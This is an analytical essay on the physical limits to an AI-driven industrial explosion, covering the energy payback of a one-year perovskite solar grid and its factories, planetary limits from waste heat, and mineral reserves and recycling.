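### A solar grid built to last one year

Most of a silicon solar panel's mass is there to protect it outdoors for 25 years. An economy that doubles every few weeks gains almost nothing from the later years of that lifespan, just as it gains little from machines that last 30 years. Binder designs a solar power system whose parts each need to work for only one year.

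The panel is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick. A machine rolls it out over the ground, like the sheeting farmers lay over soil, and fixes it with steel staples. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light so strongly that a layer half a thousandth of a millimetre thick is enough. One layer captures visible light, and the other captures the near-infrared light that passes through the first. Thin coatings of aluminium oxide keep out moisture.

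A square metre of this film weighs about 100 grams, including the staples, and takes 4.08 megajoules to make. At a sunny site it receives an average of 200 watts over the day and night. Binder assumes that it converts 25% of this into electricity and that dust, heat and wiring take a fifth of the result, which leaves 40 watts. The payback time of the film alone is

$$\frac{4{,}080{,}000 \text{ joules}}{40 \text{ watts}} = 102{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 28 \text{ hours}$$

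Making the film takes much less energy than delivering its power to factories at all hours. Copper cables carry the current to converters that raise the voltage, and aluminium lines on steel towers then carry the power 1,000 kilometres.

To supply power at night, the design uses iron-air batteries, which store energy by turning iron ore into iron and release it by letting the iron rust. They return only about 55% of the energy put into them, compared with 85 to 90% for lithium-ion batteries. But for the same storage, lithium-ion batteries need roughly ten times as much material that takes energy to produce. The strength of chemical bonds limits how much energy a kilogram of battery can hold, and producing battery materials takes a lot of energy because it involves breaking and forming similar bonds. Iron ore takes little energy to prepare because it comes out of the ground almost ready to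 use.

| Part of the system | Payback today (days) | Payback at the Gibbs floor (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Cables, converters and 1,000 km of line | 6.6 | 2.3 |
| Batteries | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Total | 10.4 | 3.4 |

(The panels take longer than 28 hours here because the system needs more of them to make up for losses in the batteries and lines.)

Distance affects the total more than any feature of the panel. The payback time falls to 4.3 days if the factories are next to the solar field and rises to 28 days if they are 3,000 kilometres away. With a 1,000-kilometre line, leaving out the batteries raises the payback time to 12.3 days, because the line has to carry all the power around noon and needs about two and a half times as much conductor.

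Fossil fuels and nuclear power have similar physical minimum payback times, from days to weeks. Binder chooses solar partly because nuclear plants are large and slow to build. Some elements in the film, such as caesium, are scarce, which limits how much film the economy can make but not how fast each sheet generates the energy used to make it.

### Counting the factories

A payback time of 10.4 days would allow a growth rate of 35 per year, or a doubling every week. That figure leaves out the energy needed to build the smelters, chip plants and machines that produce the grid. This omission hardly matters in a slow-growing economy, because the energy used to build a factory is spread over many years of output. If the economy doubles every few weeks, most factories are only weeks old, so that energy is spread over little output. Shulman also noted that a plant that makes panels for ten years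 uses more than a tenth of its construction energy in the first year, so the usual payback figures are too optimistic for fast growth.

To include this cost, Binder compares the energy used to build each plant with the energy that passes through it. An aluminium smelting cell takes about 2.6 terajoules to build. Each year it makes 810 tonnes of metal with an embodied energy of 62 terajoules, so it has to run for about 16 days before its output embodies as much energy as the cell itself. Call this the breakeven time b. If the economy grows at a rate λ per day, the average age of its equipment is 1/λ days, and the energy cost of a step that directly adds t days to the payback time becomes

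$$t\,(1 + \lambda b)$$

Aluminium smelting directly adds 2.97 days, and multiplying by its breakeven time gives 46. Making the silicon switches for the converters adds only 0.12 days directly, but the chip plant has a breakeven time of 151 days, so it contributes another 17. Over all 36 processes these products come to 154, and the payback time with factories included is

$$T = 10.4 + 154\lambda$$

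The faster the economy grows, the longer its payback time. Since growth can't exceed 1/T, the maximum rate satisfies

$$154\lambda^2 + 10.4\lambda = 1$$

The solution is a growth rate of 0.054 per day, or about 20 per year, at which the energy system could double in 13 days. The factories raise its payback time from 10.4 days to almost 19, so they account for nearly half of the total. Adding the time needed to process materials and build plants lengthens the doubling time to 16 days.

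| Design | Payback without factories (days) | Doubling with factories (days) | Doubling with factories and delays (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next to the factories, no batteries | 1.7 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Next to the factories, with batteries | 4.3 | 7.3 | 10 |
| 1,000 km away, no batteries | 12.3 | 19 | 23 |
| 1,000 km away, with batteries | 10.4 | 13 | 16 |

If direct energy use fell to the Gibbs floor of 3.4 days and the factories stayed the same, the equation would give a doubling time of ten days instead of 13, because the doubling time depends heavily on the factories. Lighter and faster factories would be at least as useful as better chemistry.

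These doubling times apply to an economy that already makes the film, batteries and lines on a large scale. They don't include the years today's industry would need to reach that scale.

### Lifetimes and other untested assumptions

The most obvious doubt about the design is whether the film would survive outdoors. CleanTechnica's *Reality Check* (2025) says flexible perovskite films are brittle and likely to crack under repeated bending or harsh weather. It also warns that damaged films could leak lead near people, which would be a serious problem for an economy that covers large areas with film and replaces it every year. According to Live in the Future, small perovskite modules in a Belgian-Cypriot outdoor test lost 7 to 8% of their performance each month, though the most durable one still had 78% of its original output after a year.

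Such losses would ruin a power company that expects its panels to last for decades, but they matter surprisingly little here. If the output of the whole system fell by 8% a month, the doubling time would rise from about 12.9 days to 13.4. Sudden failure matters more. If every part of the system stops working after L days, the growth equation becomes

$$\lambda\,(10.4 + 154\lambda) = 1 - e^{-\lambda L}$$

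where the right-hand side is the share of all the capacity ever built that still works. With a lifetime of 60 days, the system still doubles in about 13 days. A lifetime of 30 days gives 16, and one of 20 days gives 23. Below 10.4 days the system can't grow at all, because it fails before it has repaid its energy.

The design therefore needs a film that lasts a month or two, not necessarily the full year. Perovskite modules have lasted that long outdoors, but probably with better protection than a tenth of a millimetre of plastic, and a few storms could matter more than a slow loss of performance. The design could tolerate the extra energy needed to make a somewhat sturdier film. If the panels took five times as much energy to make and the factories were unchanged, the doubling time would rise to about 17 days. Ordinary silicon panels would be unsuitable because they take about a year to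 generate the energy used to make them.

The batteries depend on a catalyst made from iron, nitrogen and carbon, which researchers have shown to work for only hundreds of hours. This is a smaller risk because simpler catalysts would still return about 50% of the stored energy, rather than 55%.

Cloudy weather is another problem. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that four hours of battery storage is far too little for reliable solar power. Binder's figures for the minimal grid imply about 12 hours, enough for a night but not for several cloudy days. Twice as much storage would add a day or two to the doubling time, so it would be practical for a desert grid. Storing summer power for use in winter would add far more time.

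The estimates of each plant's weight and construction time come largely from the AI model Claude, which worked out the lightest plant that could carry out each process for a year. Claude also helped Binder design the grid. For the ten most important processes, Binder compares the results with the corresponding industries in the 2017 tables. Most of the proposed plants are up to six times lighter, and two are heavier. The fleet that delivers parts to the site is 19 times lighter, mainly because its vehicles run around the clock.

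Binder also repeats the calculation with the factories that American industry used in 2017. Not counting construction delays, the 1,000-kilometre grid with batteries then doubles in 32 days instead of 13. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on Claude's imaginary factories, but the calculation still assumes the same thin film and batteries. Even so, only very large errors would change the conclusion. If everything in the design, including the factories, required five times as much energy, the system would still double in about six weeks.

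With this system, an economy that doubled every year would be well below the limit, spending only about 4% of its energy on expanding the grid and replacing each part after a year. With the ordinary solar farms in Binder's table, annual doubling would be impossible, because it needs a growth rate of 0.69 per year and the power industry limits growth to 0.64. Energy is therefore likely to limit growth during the move away from fossil fuels, while solar panels remain heavy and built to last. Once thin, short-lived panels are available, some other part of the economy will probably become the limit. Binder thinks robots, vehicles and computer chips are more likely to limit growth because they have longer supply chains, but he finds their limits much harder to work out from physics.

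### Algae, duckweed and solar panels

Living things show that matter can capture sunlight and copy itself within days or even hours. Shulman mentions cyanobacteria, single-celled organisms that can double in as little as 12 hours, and duckweed, a small floating plant that takes a couple of days. Under good conditions, the fastest cyanobacteria and microalgae can double in a couple of hours. Because these organisms make their own food from sunlight, they are better comparisons for an energy system than the rats and fruit flies that Davidson and Hadshar used.

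Industry grows more slowly than algae and duckweed because of what it needs besides light collectors. Binder's film captures as much energy as it took to make in 28 hours, so if the economy needed nothing else, it could double in about 20 hours, faster than duckweed. The other nine days needed to recover the energy come mostly from carrying power over long distances and storing it for the night, and the factories add another eight. Algae avoid most of this delay because they grow in water that brings them nutrients, use energy where they capture it, and contain all the machinery for making another copy. But they can't generate electricity, build large, stable structures or send power to a steel mill. An industrial economy that had to do these things would still need energy to build wires, batteries and furnaces, however quickly its light collectors multiplied.

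Rob Wiblin, the interviewer in the 80,000 Hours discussion, raised a different objection to the comparison, which is that more complex organisms tend to reproduce more slowly. Simple plants double in days, small mammals probably take months, and human populations grow by only about 4% a year under very good conditions. An economy that makes computer chips is also complex, so it might take years to double.

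Shulman accepted that the trend is real but thought much of it comes from scarce food. Wild animals spend much of their energy finding food. Farm chickens with unlimited food and the right breeding grow much larger than an adult wild bird in six weeks. Humans also spend years learning, whereas a trained AI can be copied.

This reply deals well with learning but only partly with complexity. The chickens show that a large animal can grow quickly if something else supplies its energy, which suggests that energy is the bottleneck for wild animals. But this isn't evidence that a system with thousands of different parts, each made by its own specialised machines, can copy all of them in weeks. A chicken builds its organs at the same time and in the same place, from a few kinds of food, while a chip plant has to wait for equipment from many other factories.

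Nanotechnology might combine the speed of living cells with the abilities of industry. Binder points out that it would face the same physical constraints if it had to store electricity overnight and send it across a country, because its batteries and wires would obey the same chemistry and physics. Such an economy would still take weeks to double. If it could do all its work where the sunlight falls, the thickness of the light-collecting layer would become the main energy limit, and energy requirements alone would not rule out doubling every few days.

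## How much energy Earth can supply and how much heat it can shed

An energy system that doubles every year, let alone every few weeks, soon reaches the largest size its planet can support. Fuel runs out, solar panels fill the available ground, and the economy's waste heat warms the climate. *Kardashev's Conundrum* (Gurovich, 2026) puts world energy use in 2024 at about 20 terawatts. How many times larger could it become?

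### Fuels in the ground and the sea

Binder estimates that about 500 billion of the roughly 1.6 trillion barrels of oil burnt so far went into making the buildings and equipment that exist today. An economy four times as large would need three more sets of the same size, which would take 1.5 trillion barrels. That is about all the oil still recoverable with current technology, and it doesn't include fuel for transport or heating. Chemical plants can turn coal or gas into oil, so this shortage wouldn't stop growth by itself.

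Binder expects natural gas to run short when the capital stock reaches eight to ten times today's level. He finds that geology would not limit the coal supply for an economy of any plausible size, but burning that much coal would be catastrophic for the climate long before it ran out.

Nachtrieb and Smith list the energy in each of the main fuels. The table converts their figures into the number of years each fuel could meet all of the world's demand on its own.

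| Fuel | At today's energy use | If use grows 2% a year | If use doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 910 years | 150 years | 9 years |
| Oil | 53 years | 36 years | 5 years |
| Natural gas | 43 years | 31 years | 5 years |
| Uranium | 9 years | 8 years | 3 years |
| Deuterium | 25 billion years | 1,000 years | 34 years |

Their oil figure is four times Binder's, probably because it includes deposits that would be very expensive to extract. If energy use doubled every year, the extra oil would last less than two years. Uranium looks scarce mainly because present reactors release under 1% of the energy in it. Reactors that breed new fuel could release up to about a hundred times as much, which would let uranium supply about as much energy as coal.

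Deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, is a fuel for nuclear fusion. A cubic metre of seawater contains about 33 grams of it, enough to release as much energy as some 2,000 barrels of oil. The oceans hold over 20 million times as much energy in deuterium as all the other fuels in the table combined. This estimate assumes reactors that run on deuterium alone, which are harder to build than the deuterium-tritium reactors that most fusion projects are developing. If engineers do build them, heat will become a problem on Earth long before fuel runs short.

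### How much sunlight people could use

About 174,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere, almost 9,000 times current energy use. MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate of room for 10,000-fold growth is essentially this figure, and Nachtrieb and Smith use it as their ceiling for solar power. No real system could collect all of it, because air and clouds block nearly half and panels turn only part of the rest into electricity.

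Shulman has estimated that solar power could supply more than a thousand times as much energy as people use now. Binder's figure for panels on all the world's land, in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*, is 6 petawatts, or 6,000 terawatts. That is about 330 times the 18 terawatts he uses for today. His assumptions about the panels reproduce the total:

$$149 \times 10^{12}\ \text{m}^2 \times 200\ \text{W/m}^2 \times 0.25 \times 0.8 \approx 6 \times 10^{15}\ \text{W}$$

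The first number is the world's land area. The others are the sunlight at a sunny site and the efficiency and losses of his plastic film.

Most of the gap between the two estimates comes from the oceans. Shulman includes floating panels, and Earth's whole surface is 3.4 times as large as its land. He also expects solar systems eventually to turn 30% or more of sunlight into useful energy, compared with Binder's 20%. Together, these differences would raise Binder's 330 to about 1,700. Shulman's total is lower because he covers most, but not all, of the surface, and because sunlight averaged over the planet is weaker than at Binder's sunny site.

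Both estimates seem generous. Binder's 200 watts per square metre is reasonable for a desert but too high for Siberia or Antarctica. His design with batteries and 1,000-kilometre lines also needs 50% more panels to make up for losses, so only about 4 of the 6 petawatts would reach the factories. Few people would agree to cover farms, forests and cities with panels. Panels on deserts alone, which make up about a third of the land, would produce roughly 2 petawatts, or 110 times today's energy use. Going from there to Shulman's thousandfold increase would take a little over three doublings, or 110 years at 2% growth.

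Other natural flows are much smaller. Binder leaves out wind and hydropower as too limited in scale. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2025) gives the heat from radioactive decay inside the Earth as 0.074 watts per square metre. Over the whole planet that is 38 terawatts, about twice what people use now, and nobody could capture more than a small part of it.

### Why using energy warms the planet

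Nearly all the energy people use turns into heat. A data centre heats the air around it as fast as it draws electricity, and a lorry loses its energy through its engine, tyres and brakes. Space is a vacuum, so the Earth can get rid of this heat only by radiating it. By the Stefan-Boltzmann law, the power that a surface radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. When the planet's temperature is steady,

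$$F + Q = \sigma T^4$$

where F is the sunlight the Earth absorbs, about 238 watts per square metre, and Q is the extra heat from human energy use. The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. T is the temperature at which the Earth radiates to space, about 255 kelvin, or −18 °C. The surface is warmer, at 288 kelvin or 15 °C, because greenhouse gases trap heat near the ground.

If people used 60 times as much energy as today and none of it came from sunlight, they would use 1,200 terawatts, or 2.4 watts per square metre, which is 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. To radiate 1% more power, the planet has to warm by about a quarter of 1% of 255 kelvin, or 0.6 kelvin. Energy use would reach this level in two centuries if it grew by 2% a year, and in six years if it doubled every year.

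The actual warming would be greater, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground. Greenhouse gases from human activity now trap about 2.7 watts per square metre, so an economy that used 60 times as much energy as the world does now, all from fusion and with no carbon emissions, would eventually warm the planet about as much as today's greenhouse gases will.

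Direct heating is tiny for now. Balbi and Lingam put it at 0.04 watts per square metre, and *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* (2020) calculates that it warms the planet by 0.012 kelvin. According to *The Structural Case for the Eco-Civilization Paradigm* (2026), it equals one thirty-sixth of the energy Earth gains each year from its present imbalance.

Regional effects would appear earlier than global ones, because cities and industrial areas release most of the heat. *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (2014) projects that energy use will pass 100 terawatts by 2100. If that heat spread evenly, it would warm the world by about 0.05 kelvin, but the climate simulations cited there give continental-scale warming of 0.4 to 0.9 kelvin. Balbi and Lingam compared their simple equation with simulations of the United States and western Europe. The equation gave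 0.36 kelvin, which is roughly right but a little below the 0.44 to 0.54 kelvin from the simulations.

### Solar panels, fusion and power from space

Fusion, fission and fossil fuels release energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel, so all of it adds to the planet's heat. A solar panel uses sunlight that would have reached the ground anyway, so it adds heat mainly by being darker than the surface it covers. Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfectly black panels would add heat equal to as little as 30% of the energy they capture, because the Earth as a whole reflects 30% of the sunlight that reaches it.

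This figure is too favourable to solar power, because it assumes that all the light a panel absorbs becomes useful energy. A square metre of bright desert that receives 200 watts of sunlight and reflects 35% absorbs 130 watts. A panel in the same place that reflects only 10% absorbs 180 watts, so it adds 50 watts of heat, and with Binder's efficiency it delivers 40 watts of electricity. (The electricity also becomes heat when used, but those 40 watts are already part of the 180.) Each watt of solar electricity therefore adds 1.25 watts of heat.

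A fusion plant that turned 40% of its heat into electricity would add 2.5 watts of heat for each watt of electricity it delivered, twice as much as the desert panels. The same panels would add no heat if they covered dark ground that reflected only 10% of the sunlight.

Solar power could therefore overheat the planet too. If such panels covered all the deserts, they would warm it by about 1.3 kelvin before feedbacks, while fusion plants with the same 2-petawatt output would warm it by 2.6. Panels on ice and snow would cause more warming than panels on sand, and Shulman notes that people would have to make other surfaces more reflective to compensate. Perfectly black panels over the entire planet would warm it by about 27 kelvin, according to Balbi and Lingam's equation.

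Collectors in orbit could beam power down as microwaves or laser light. They would capture sunlight that would otherwise have missed the Earth, so all the energy they sent down would add to the planet's heat, as fusion power would. But the waste heat from turning sunlight into electricity would be released in orbit, so beamed power would probably heat the planet less than a fusion plant with the same output.

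### How much warming is too much

To estimate how long energy use could grow exponentially before an Earth-like planet became uninhabitable, Balbi and Lingam use three temperature thresholds from earlier research. A rapid rise of 6 kelvin might cause a worldwide collapse of biodiversity. A rise of 12 kelvin would make large parts of the Earth too hot for humans and most other mammals. A rise of 42 kelvin would bring the average surface temperature to 330 kelvin, at which enough water vapour could reach the upper atmosphere for the planet to slowly lose its water.

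The table shows how much non-solar energy would produce each temperature rise. It uses Balbi and Lingam's method of applying the percentage increase to the surface temperature of 288 kelvin, which gives slightly more warming than applying it to 255 kelvin.

| Warming | Energy use compared with today | Time at 2% growth | Time if use doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 K | 520 times | 310 years | 9 years |
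| 12 K | 1,070 times | 350 years | 10 years |
| 42 K | 4,400 times | 420 years | 12 years |
| 85 K (boiling) | 11,000 times | 465 years | 13 years |

Balbi and Lingam conclude that 1% annual growth in energy use would end habitable conditions within about 1,000 years. They count from around 1800, when exponential growth began and people used about a thirtieth as much energy as now. From today's level, 1% growth would reach the 6-kelvin threshold in about 630 years and the 42-kelvin threshold in about 840.

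If the economy somehow released only a tenth as much heat per unit of energy used, it would reach the threshold 230 years later with growth of 1% a year, and a little over three years later if it doubled every year. But in either case it could use ten times as much energy before reaching the threshold.

### Boiling in 67 years

Nachtrieb and Smith express the time to any limit as

$$t = \frac{k}{r}$$

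where r is the growth rate of energy use and k is the logarithm from the earlier formulas for stocks and flows. They get a k of 9.1 for all the sunlight that reaches the Earth and 10 for enough waste heat to bring the surface to the boiling point of water. For the deuterium in the oceans, k lies between 19 and 22, depending on the growth rate. At 15% growth a year, energy use would match the sunlight after 61 years, boil the planet after 67 and exhaust the deuterium after about 147.

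At any of the growth rates considered, a fusion economy on Earth would boil the planet in about half the time it would take to run out of deuterium. Even if energy use grew by only 2% a year, by the time the deuterium ran out the Earth would have to radiate at over 4,000 kelvin to shed the heat. If energy use instead levelled off at 1,200 terawatts, the deuterium would last about 400 million years.

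The figure of 67 years has some problems. A minor one is that a k of 10 measures warming from 255 kelvin, but the surface, which has to reach boiling point, is at 288 kelvin. Starting from 288 kelvin gives a k of 9.3 and a date five years earlier.

The growth rate is much more doubtful. AI's demand for electricity has grown by 15% a year over the last five years, but AI used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, or roughly 0.25% of all energy. Nachtrieb and Smith's formula applies the 15% growth rate to all energy use. If only AI's energy use grew at that rate, boiling would come about 40 years later. Their simulation does treat AI and other demand separately. In it, solar panels cover the Earth's surface by about 2100 and fusion keeps expanding until the deuterium runs out in 2200, but the planet would have passed their own boiling point decades before then.

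We also have little reason to expect growth to continue at any constant rate for so long. Gurovich finds that a straight line fits world energy use from 1965 to 2024 as well as exponential growth of 2% a year does. The straight line adds about 0.24 terawatts a year. At that pace, energy use would reach 1,200 terawatts in about 4,800 years, compared with about 200 years under exponential growth.

In 1969 the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko also extrapolated from the growth rate of the time. He warned that heat from human energy use would rival the heat from the Sun in less than two hundred years. That would require energy use to grow by about 5% a year, more than double the average rate since. Nachtrieb and Smith themselves list things that could slow the growth of AI's energy demand, including higher electricity prices, more efficient hardware and a shortage of training data.

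The 67-year figure could still be right, or even too long, because an industrial explosion could grow much faster than 15% a year. If energy use doubled every year, the planet would be 6 kelvin warmer in nine years. History since 1965 is a poor guide to how fast an economy that builds its own workers would grow, and AI's recent electricity demand is very weak evidence for such growth. The formula is therefore better for comparing limits than for predicting when anyone will reach them.

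Boiling is also a poor threshold. A small fraction of that warming would put people in serious trouble, and Balbi and Lingam expect their equation to understate the rise because it leaves out changes in the atmosphere. Setting the threshold at 12 kelvin of warming instead brings the date forward by only about 16 years at 15% growth, but it cuts the energy people can use by a factor of ten.

A civilisation that wanted to preserve its climate would stop increasing its energy use much earlier still. If it accepted 0.6 kelvin of warming before feedbacks, it could release 1,200 terawatts of extra heat. Within that limit, it could get about 480 terawatts of electricity from fusion alone, or about 960 from solar panels on bright desert alone. The deserts have room for twice that many panels, so the civilisation would reach its warming limit before it ran short of sunlight or land.

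### Making room for more heat

The heat limit is less rigid than the supply of sunlight, because people could change how much heat the Earth absorbs or radiates. If they removed the greenhouse gases they have added to the air, the planet would shed another 2.7 watts per square metre at its present temperature. That would offset the direct heat from almost 70 times today's energy use.

Reducing the sunlight Earth absorbs would also work. Balbi and Lingam mention particles in the upper atmosphere, shades in space and moving Earth to a wider orbit. A shade that reduced absorbed sunlight by 1% would offset 1,200 terawatts of other heat, but it would leave less light for solar panels. Mullan and Haqq-Misra (2018) also point out, in *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, that running such a system takes power, which adds heat.

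If a shade blocked all sunlight, people could release up to about 120,000 terawatts from fusion or beamed power without warming the planet, given the present atmosphere. That is some 6,000 times today's use, but plants would need artificial light to survive. Any further growth in energy use would have to happen off Earth. Several companies already plan to put data centres in orbit, where the computers could radiate their heat directly into space.

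## Minerals and other materials

A solar grid needs copper for its cables, iron for its batteries and small amounts of much rarer elements for its panels. Unlike sunlight, these elements are in fixed supply on Earth, but using them doesn't destroy them. The limit therefore depends on how much people can mine, what mining costs, and how much they recover from worn-out equipment.

### Reserves, resources and ordinary rock

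The US Geological Survey (USGS, 2026) defines a resource as a concentration of a mineral that miners could extract at a profit now or might be able to in future, including deposits that geologists expect to exist but haven't found. Reserves are the part of the known resource that miners could extract at a profit today. Both are far smaller than the total amount of the mineral in the Earth's crust, because most of that amount is scattered through ordinary rock. According to USGS's *Tin Statistics and Information*, the crust averages 63 parts per million of copper and 2 of tin.

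Mining companies explore no further than their business requires, so the USGS describes reserves as a "working inventory". In 1970 the world's copper reserves were about 280 million tonnes. Miners have since produced 712 million tonnes, and reserves have grown to 980 million. *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026) gives unmined identified resources, including those reserves, as 1.5 billion tonnes and undiscovered resources as 3.5 billion.

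This is good evidence that exploration and better technology can outpace depletion when output grows by a few per cent a year, but weaker evidence about an industrial explosion. If copper production doubled every year from today's 23 million tonnes, miners would extract those 712 million tonnes in under five years, leaving much less time to find new deposits.

### What poorer ore costs

The average grade of copper ore (the share of it that is copper) has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to about 0.5% today because miners take the richest ore first. Producing a tonne of metal from ore of grade G requires 1/G tonnes of rock, or 200 tonnes at 0.5% and 400 at 0.25%. The energy and equipment needed for digging and crushing rise roughly in proportion to the amount of rock, but those needed for smelting stay the same because mills first concentrate the ore to a standard grade. Across 34 metals, halving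 the grade raises the energy used by the whole supply chain by about half.

In 1976 the geologist Brian Skinner argued that the energy needed to extract scarce metals such as copper, nickel and tin jumps once ore falls below a certain grade. In ore with more than about 0.1% copper, the metal forms its own mineral grains, which a mill can separate. Below that grade, the copper atoms sit inside common silicate minerals, and a refinery would have to break down the whole rock chemically, which might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Iron, aluminium, silicon and titanium have no such jump.

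If producing copper from ordinary rock took 100 to 1,000 times the present 37 megajoules per kilogram, today's copper output would require 2.7 to 27 terawatts, compared with about 20 terawatts for all of today's energy use. A larger energy supply wouldn't reduce copper's share if demand for copper grew in proportion.

Binder tests how much poorer ore would slow an automated economy. He estimates that over the first several doublings, mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc would need two to three times as much capital per tonne of metal, and iron mines about one and a half times. In his input-output model, this lowers the growth rate by only about 0.02, from 0.79 per year, and lengthens the doubling time by about a week. Mining makes up roughly 4% of the supply chain behind investment, and a fast-growing economy mostly needs steel, for which ore is plentiful. (Oil and gas account for most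 of the larger fall in his main results.)

The result seems solid for the first few doublings, but it can't extend much further. People still use nearly all the copper ever mined, some 800 million tonnes, so doubling the capital stock with present methods would take another 800 million. If miners extracted all 5 billion tonnes of identified and undiscovered resources, the stock could grow to about seven times its present size, less than three doublings. Binder thinks his cost estimates probably stop holding for an economy ten times as large, because the ore would be close to Skinner's barrier. Well before then, manufacturers would have to use other materials for much of what copper does now.

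### Elements for a larger power system

Binder also adds up the materials in his thin-film solar grid. The table gives his figures in millions of tonnes for a grid that supplies 100 terawatts (TW), five times today's energy use, and for grids of 1 and 6 petawatts (PW). The last column shows how large the grid would have to be to contain all of today's reserves of each material.

| Element | 100 TW | 1 PW | 6 PW | Reserves | Resources | Grid that uses up reserves |
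|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.3 | 3.1 | 18 | under 0.2 | no estimate | 60 TW |
| Iodine | 9 | 91 | 540 | 6.3 | 90,000 (seawater) | 70 TW |
| Tin | 1.2 | 12 | 74 | 6 | no estimate | 480 TW |
| Nickel | 26 | 260 | 1,550 | 140 | 350 | 540 TW |
| Copper | 88 | 880 | 5,270 | 980 | 1,500 | 1,100 TW |
| Iron | 2,750 | 27,500 | 164,000 | 87,000 | 260,000 | 3,200 TW |

(After losses, panels on all the world's land would deliver about 4 petawatts, so that grid would need a third less than the 6-petawatt column shows.)

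Caesium runs out first. The film contains less than a tenth of a gram per square metre, in the layers that absorb light, and Binder expects that engineers could design a film without it. Rubidium can replace caesium in many uses, but Tuck (2026) notes in *Cesium* that it is no easier to obtain. Miners could also turn to poorer deposits. *Global pegmatite-hosted lithium, cesium, and rubidium resources*, a USGS dataset, shows that deposits fall into two groups, with typical grades of 2.40% and 0.035% caesium oxide. The poorer group would require about 70 times as much rock per tonne of caesium, but only a quarter of a kilogram of rock for each square metre of film. If this rock took as much energy to process as copper ore, using it would add about 1% to the energy needed to make the film. It is unclear whether these deposits contain enough caesium.

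Iodine is harder to leave out, because it makes up about half the weight of the light-absorbing crystals. Schnebele (2026), in *Iodine*, estimates that the oceans hold 90 billion tonnes, far more than any grid on Earth could use, but at a concentration of only 0.06 parts per million. Getting the 2.4 grams in a square metre of film would take 40 tonnes of seawater, and just lifting that water ten metres would use about as much energy as making the film. The grid could easily supply this extra energy. Some seaweeds collect iodine without any pumping, and they were a major source before 1959.

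The present size of the iodine industry is a more immediate difficulty. Producers outside the United States make about 34,000 tonnes a year, so a 100-terawatt grid would need around 270 years of their output. The copper and tin for the same grid equal about four years of world production. Low production of an element can therefore slow growth for a while even if the planet has plenty of it.

Tin and nickel reserves run out at about the same grid size. *Tin* (Friedline, 2026) calls the world's tin resources extensive but gives no total. Nearly all the grid's nickel is in a metal mesh inside the batteries. Nickel resources on land would be enough for a grid of about 1.3 petawatts. *Nickel* (Stewart, 2026) cites an estimate of 4.5 billion tonnes of nickel in seabed deposits, almost three times what a 6-petawatt grid would need. No company had begun commercial mining there by 2025, mainly because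 the international rules were unfinished.

Binder writes that copper would limit the grid only after panels covered most of the land. This is true only if miners find and extract the undiscovered resources, since the identified ones would run out at 1.7 petawatts. But aluminium could replace copper in cables and transformer windings, which contain almost all of the grid's copper. An aluminium wire that carries the same current is thicker but weighs half as much. Aluminium takes twice as much energy per kilogram to produce, so the two wires take about the same energy to make. Aluminium also makes up 8% of the Earth's crust.

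The table leaves out everything that the grid would power. Today's economy contains about 40 grams of copper for each watt it uses, while Binder's grid needs less than one gram per watt. Copper would therefore limit motors, buildings and appliances long before it limited the grid.

### Recycling a grid every year

A grid that lasts only a year needs far more recycling than one made of ordinary solar panels. Suppose the grid contains M tonnes of an element and the total supply is R tonnes. Building the grid uses M tonnes, and every yearly replacement loses whatever share the recyclers fail to recover. For the supply to last N years, they have to recover at least

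$$r = 1 - \frac{R/M - 1}{N}$$

A 1-petawatt grid contains 884 million tonnes of copper. Without recycling, the identified resources of 1.5 billion tonnes would supply it for less than two years. To make them last a century, recyclers would have to recover 99.3% of the copper each year. If miners could also extract the undiscovered resources, 95.3% would be enough. Tin reserves could supply a 100-terawatt grid for a century at a recovery rate of 96%.

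These rates are high partly because the equipment lasts only one year, and people could build sturdier equipment once growth slowed. If the same grid lasted five years, the identified copper resources would be enough for a century with 96.5% of the copper recovered at each replacement.

Recycling matters less while the grid is expanding. If the grid doubles every year, each year's construction takes twice the material in the old grid, so even perfect recycling supplies only half of what is needed. Without recycling, reaching a given size uses about twice as much material as the finished grid contains. Poor recycling would therefore cause shortages about one doubling earlier, but would make a large grid impossible to maintain for long.

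Scrap now provides about 30% of the US copper supply and 60% of US nickel consumption, while producers recycle only small amounts of iodine. These figures don't measure what share of discarded material recyclers recover. In a growing market, scrap would be a small share of supply even if recyclers recovered everything, because the equipment being discarded dates from when the market was smaller. Much of the copper scrap is also factory offcuts rather than old equipment.

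A better comparison is caesium formate, a dense drilling fluid that oil companies rent and then return. Recyclers recover nearly 85% of it. A grid operator that knew where every panel was might do better, though the rare elements are in layers less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Used film would still be a rich ore, with about 2.4% iodine by weight, some 400,000 times the concentration in seawater, and more than twice the caesium concentration of the poorer deposits. Recovery rates above 95% seem plausible for the metal in cables, but much less certain for the elements in the film.

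### The Limits to Growth

The best-known argument that shortages will end economic growth comes from *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for the Club of Rome, an international think tank. Their computer model, World3, links population, capital, farming, pollution and non-renewable resources. In its "standard run", industry grows exponentially until resources become scarce. Extracting what remains then takes more and more capital, which leaves less for everything else, and output collapses. Doubling the initial resources delays the collapse, and pollution causes it instead. No collapse occurs in the scenario where people hold population and production steady.

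Poorer deposits also require more capital in Binder's test, but he treats each metal separately and finds that iron, the metal the economy needs most, remains cheap. World3 instead combines all non-renewable resources into a single stock, so its economy can't switch from a scarce resource to a plentiful one.

Graham Turner compared World3's scenarios with later data in 2008 and 2012 and found that the standard run fitted best. Gaya Herrington's *Update to limits to growth* found in 2021 that two others fitted best, one with doubled resources and one with rapid technical progress. Industrial output grows for decades in all three scenarios, so a good fit to past growth is weak evidence of which kind of decline, if any, will follow.

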